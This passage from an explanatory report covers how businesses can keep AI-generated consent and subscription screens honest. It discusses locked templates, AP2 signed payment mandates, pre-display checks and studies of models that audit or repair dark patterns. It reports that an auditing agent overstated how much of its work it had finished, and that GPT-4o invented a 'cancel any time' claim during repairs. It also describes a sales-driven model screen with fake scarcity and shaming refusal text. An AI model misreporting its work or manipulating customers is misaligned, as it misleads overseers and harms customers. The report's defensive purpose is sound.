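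3. The model receives the record so that it can explain the offer, but it cannot change the record or the template.
4. When the customer presses the button, the app sends back the record's identifier, and the billing system charges only what that record allows.

If the price changes before she presses the button, the program has to show her a new screen.

This ensures that the price on the screen matches the price the customer pays, but not that either matches the linked terms. If the terms require customers to pay for at least twelve months and the record has no field for a minimum term, every screen will omit that requirement. Somebody therefore has to read the terms and add a field to the record for each one that would surprise a customer.

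Customers will also ask the model about these matters. If a customer types "Can I leave in March?", the model can insert a placeholder, which the software replaces with the approved sentence about cancelling. A filter can then block any explanation in which the model itself wrote an amount, a date or a word such as "cancel" or "commitment". The filter would miss "leave whenever you like", so the gym also needs a check on meaning, which is less reliable.

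Approved components reduce the risk further, but if they are small parts, like those in A2UI's catalogue, the model can still put the wrong label on a button. A consent screen needs one large, locked component that holds the terms, the notice and both buttons. The model can select this component and write a sentence or two above it, but it cannot reword a label or put a discount reminder between the notice and the buttons.

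The locked component also needs a way for users to back out. Chen and colleagues audited generated shop components and found a fault that was missing from their catalogue of deceptive designs. They named it "no way back", and it appeared in more than 30 components, including a shopping cart that didn't let customers remove anything.

In an assistant's approval request, the software can build the line "Delete 3 branches on the shared server" from the command that the assistant is about to run, and print the assistant's own explanation underneath. The user then sees the real action even if the assistant has misunderstood her. This works for simple commands, but no template can reliably summarise a Python program that the assistant has just written.

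### Signed authorisations for purchases by an assistant

When an assistant buys something for a user, the seller also needs evidence of what the user allowed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open format for such evidence. On 28 April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The documentation still described version 0.2 in August. The details may change, because a FIDO working group is developing the protocol further, along with a similar framework from Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

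Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user authorises a purchase through two signed electronic documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what she is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how she pays and goes to the companies that process the payment. What she signs depends on whether she is present.

When she is present, the gym's server puts together the final offer and signs it. The assistant prepares the two mandates and passes them to a screen where she sees the offer and approves it. Each mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the text of the gym's offer. If anyone changes $30 to $35, the code no longer matches, and the gym must reject the mandate.

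**She is absent.** She signs conditions in advance, such as a gym near work for at most $35 a month. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires that the assistant first repeat back what it thinks she wants and that she confirm by authenticating herself, for example with a fingerprint. When the assistant finds an offer, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The gym then checks the offer against her conditions using ordinary code, not a language model. If the gym is unsure whether it can meet her request, it can insist that she come back and confirm.

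In AP2, the screen on which she approves the purchase is called the trusted surface, and no language model may run it or do any of its processing. A fully generated screen therefore cannot be a trusted surface. AP2 divides the work much as the gym's template does, with the model preparing the purchase and ordinary code displaying it for approval.

A valid pair of mandates is strong evidence that the gym made this offer, that someone using the customer's credentials approved either the offer or conditions that it meets, and that nobody altered it afterwards. But AP2 lets a merchant rely on a list of trusted assistant suppliers instead of the user's own credential, in which case the evidence is only as reliable as the supplier's assurance.

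The mandates do not prove that she understood the deal. The specification treats them as evidence of what the user saw, but this is too strong, because the signature covers the data and not its appearance. The signature would be the same if the screen displayed the price in small grey type. AP2 also leaves the contents of the offer to the merchant and other standards. If the gym omits the twelve-month minimum from the signed offer, her signature does not cover it.

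Conditions that she signs in advance have a further weakness, because the assistant drafts them. If she wants to avoid a long commitment, the gym's software can check for that only if somebody has defined a condition for minimum terms and the gym's offer states its minimum term in a matching field. Repeating the task back to her gives her a chance to notice that the condition is missing, but people who routinely approve requests may approve this one too.

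The card industry is working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by AI agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes proposed services that would let companies involved in a payment register what a consumer authorised and look it up before, during and after the transaction. The article also reports that 56% of surveyed consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

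### Checking each screen before it appears

Companies can run some tests before launch. InfoLawGroup advises them to scan every new release of a model for shaming language, invented scarcity and emotional manipulation. Chen and colleagues suggest a separate checklist for each type of component. The checklist for a banner with deals, for example, would cover countdowns, limited-time claims and missing prices.

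Such tests reduce the number of faulty screens, but the gym still needs to check each screen just before a customer sees it. A conventional program can do most of this checking in a fraction of a second.

| Check | What the program does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Required text | Compares every fixed sentence with the approved version | A sentence elsewhere that contradicts it |
| Visibility | Measures where the text appears on this phone and whether anything covers it | A keyboard that opens later |
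| Contrast | Compares the text with its background, and each link with the words beside it | Small type and clutter |
| Button label | Looks for the label on a list approved for the customer's country and language, and for the same words in the notice | A different description earlier in a chat |
| Refusal | Compares the two buttons' size, colour and number of taps | Wording that makes refusal embarrassing |
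| Tick-boxes | Confirms that each box starts empty and that required ones block the button | Whether the customer read the text |

The program should run on the customer's device after the app has laid out the page, because enlarged text or a dark theme can spoil a screen that was correct on the server.

A good score on one of these checks does not make a notice conspicuous. The usual measure of contrast runs from 1, for identical colours, to 21, for black on white. Web accessibility guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 for ordinary text. Grok's white links on a black background would have scored about 21, but the judge found the notice inadequate.

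If a screen fails any check, or the checking program crashes or takes too long, the app should show a fixed screen that a lawyer has approved. The customer can still join the gym, but without the generated explanation.

Asking the model to try again after a failed check is riskier than it seems, because each attempt gives a faulty screen another chance to pass. Suppose every version has the same fault, and the check misses it one time in four. If the attempts are independent, the fault has a 76% chance of reaching the customer within five attempts. A screen that eventually passes may still be bad. The gym should also count failures by language and device, since a sudden rise in one group often points to a common cause.

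### How well models find deceptive designs

Ordinary code cannot judge whether an explanation is misleading, so a seller might use a second model to review it. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) describes the most detailed recent test of this idea, though on a related task. An auditing agent built on GPT-5 visited the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, and looked for deceptive designs in the pages where Californians can ask what data a company holds about them.

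Two human reviewers checked 100 of these sites, and their results served as the answer key for eight types of deceptive design. The researchers tried four sets of instructions, each building on the one before.

| Instructions to the agent | Share of the faults it found | Share of its alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the eight designs | 60.1% | 61.0% |
| Also told that it was an auditor | 73.3% | 49.9% |
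| Also given worked examples | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| Also shown step-by-step reasoning | 74.4% | 88.0% |

Telling the agent that it was an auditor made it raise more alarms, but half of them were wrong. The worked examples helped most. The improvement from step-by-step reasoning could be due to chance. The researchers drew many of the examples from the same 100 sites on which they scored the agent, so the agent might do worse on unfamiliar sites, but models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

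The agent found every case in which something distracting competed with the control the user needed, and 90.9% of the cases with unnecessary steps. It found only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information, which was below its average. The information was often inside a section that the agent had to open, or behind a link that did not look like one. This weakness matters for consent because a hidden renewal term is the fault that a subscription seller most needs to catch.

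Unlike an outside auditor, the seller knows what the screen should contain. It can use a simple program to check that the approved renewal sentence is present, and then needs the second model only to look for contradictions and misleading emphasis.

The agent also overestimated how much it had done. It reported completing 95% of its visits to the first 100 sites and 89% of its visits to the other 356. Under stricter criteria applied by Sun and colleagues, the figures fell to 87% and 79%. A seller should therefore treat an unfinished check as a failure, even if the checking model reports success.

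Human judgement is not a perfect standard either. On their first 20 sites, the two reviewers' agreement scored about 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 0.74 on the next 20.

If a generator makes few mistakes, the agent's false alarms would far outnumber its correct ones. The study's results imply that the agent raised a false alarm in about 6% of the cases with no fault. At the same rates, if it checked 200,000 screens for a type of fault that 200 of them had, it would catch about 149 of the faulty screens and stop about 12,000 good ones. Sending 12,000 screens to human reviewers would be expensive. Replacing them with the fixed screen would cost very little, which is another reason to have one ready.

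### Whether models can repair what they find

A repaired screen can contain new mistakes. The 45% success rate mentioned earlier comes from Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Detect, Just Correct*. They gave GPT-4o the code of 26 page designs, 22 deceptive and four fair. They told it "Make that less manipulative", then fed each result back to it, for ten rounds in total. They repeated the process five times for each design.

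The third round gave the best results. For the deceptive designs, GPT-4o had removed the manipulation completely in 45% of cases and partly in another 24%, but it had broken the page in 16%. It sometimes removed shaming language from a refusal button and then made the button look disabled. In one design, it reversed the meaning of a question, so people would have chosen the opposite of what they wanted. It also changed a product's size from XXL to XL.

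The researchers then wrote a longer instruction with twelve rules based on these errors. By the third round, this instruction removed the manipulation completely in 72% of cases and partly in 19%. In 3% of cases, GPT-4o still broke the page, invented facts or changed essential information. Only one researcher rated these results, whereas two had agreed on the ratings for the short instruction.

One invented fact, that customers could cancel a subscription at any time, appeared with the short instruction and occasionally with the long one. A repair like this would make the gym's unclear screen false. A model's repair may be useful to a designer who will read it, but the gym should not show one to a customer unless it passes every check again. Even then, the operative terms should come from the record.

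### What 3,000 clean screens prove

Suppose the gym belongs to a chain that generates 200,000 consent screens a month. Its staff inspect 3,000 at random and find no faults. If a share *p* of all the screens were faulty, the chance of finding no faulty screens in the sample would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. At a fault rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. The chain can therefore be 95% confident that its fault rate is no higher than 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of screens inspected is a quick way to get this limit.

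A rate of 0.1% still allows 200 faulty screens a month, each seen by a customer who can dispute her consent.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors notice every fault. If they notice only 74.4%, as the auditing agent did, the limit rises to about 0.13%, or 270 screens. If the fault is hidden information and they notice 40.5%, the limit rises to about 0.25%, or 490 screens.

Faults in generated screens are likely to cluster because they often share a cause, such as a poor translation or a layout that breaks on one phone model. The 0.1% limit still holds for the month as a whole, provided every screen had the same chance of selection, but it guarantees very little for any one group of customers.

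Suppose 2,000 of the 200,000 screens are in Polish. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 of them. Finding no fault in those 30 is compatible with a fault rate of almost 10%, so all 200 of the faulty screens that the overall result allows could belong to Polish speakers. One in ten Polish speakers would then have a faulty screen, even though the chain's report showed no faults.

Clusters cause worse problems if the selection is not random. Inspectors who read only English may skip the Polish screens, and a sample from the first week of the month will miss a fault that a model update introduced in the third week.

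The chain can improve the test without inspecting more screens. If it inspects 300 in each of ten groups and finds no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 1% in every group. For small groups, it can invent customers before launch and generate any number of test screens. Finding no faults in 3,000 Polish test screens would lower the limit to 0.1%, if the invented customers resemble real ones. The chain should inspect a larger share of membership sign-up and cancellation screens than of other screens, because Chen and colleagues found so many faults in them.

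### One subscription screen, corrected

On 5 December 2026, a customer asks the gym's app about early classes. The offer is a free month, followed by at least twelve monthly payments of $30 and then renewal until she cancels. A model with a sales target and no fixed text might produce this screen, from top to bottom:

- "6 a.m. classes are filling up! Only 2 places left at this price"
- "First month free. Cancel any time."
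- "Paying with Visa ending 4417"
- a ticked box, "Use my location for class tips and partner offers"
- a large orange button, "See if it suits me"
- a small grey link, "No thanks, I'd rather not get fit"
- in the smallest type, "$30/mo after trial. By signing up you agree to our Terms"

The corrected screen leaves one line to the model and takes everything else from the template and the record.

| Corrected screen, from top to bottom | Reason for the change |
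|---|---|
| "You asked about early classes. Elm Street has them at 6 a.m. on weekdays." (generated) | The model had invented the shortage of places, which is deceptive |
| "Free until 4 January 2027, then $30 a month. You must make at least 12 payments, $360 in total. After that, your membership renews at $30 a month until you cancel." | "Cancel any time" contradicted the terms, and the renewal was in small type and incomplete |
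| "To cancel, open Membership in the app and press Cancel. Your membership can end on 4 January 2028 at the earliest." | The model had left out how to cancel |
| "Choose a card: Visa ending 4417 or a new card", with neither selected | US federal law requires the seller to disclose the terms before it obtains the card details |
| An empty box, "I agree to pay $30 a month as described above" | California requires express consent to the renewal terms |
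| An empty box, "I agree to the Terms of Use. They send disputes to arbitration, so I give up a jury trial." | The old notice referred to "signing up", but no button used those words; Pennsylvania's appeals court wants the jury waiver on the screen |
| Two buttons of the same size and colour, "Join and pay $30 a month after the free month" and "Don't join" | The old label hid the payment, and the old refusal was faint and insulting |
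| No question about location | A ticked box is not valid consent in the EU, and one answer cannot cover both class tips and advertising |

The app can ask about location later, with a separate question for each purpose and equally prominent "Yes" and "No" buttons. After the customer joins, it emails her a copy of the screen and the terms.

For a customer in the EU, the template changes the price to euros and labels the first button "Order with obligation to pay", because a European court would judge the button by its own words. It also removes the sentence about a jury trial and adds the fourteen-day right to withdraw. The model's line about early classes can stay the same.
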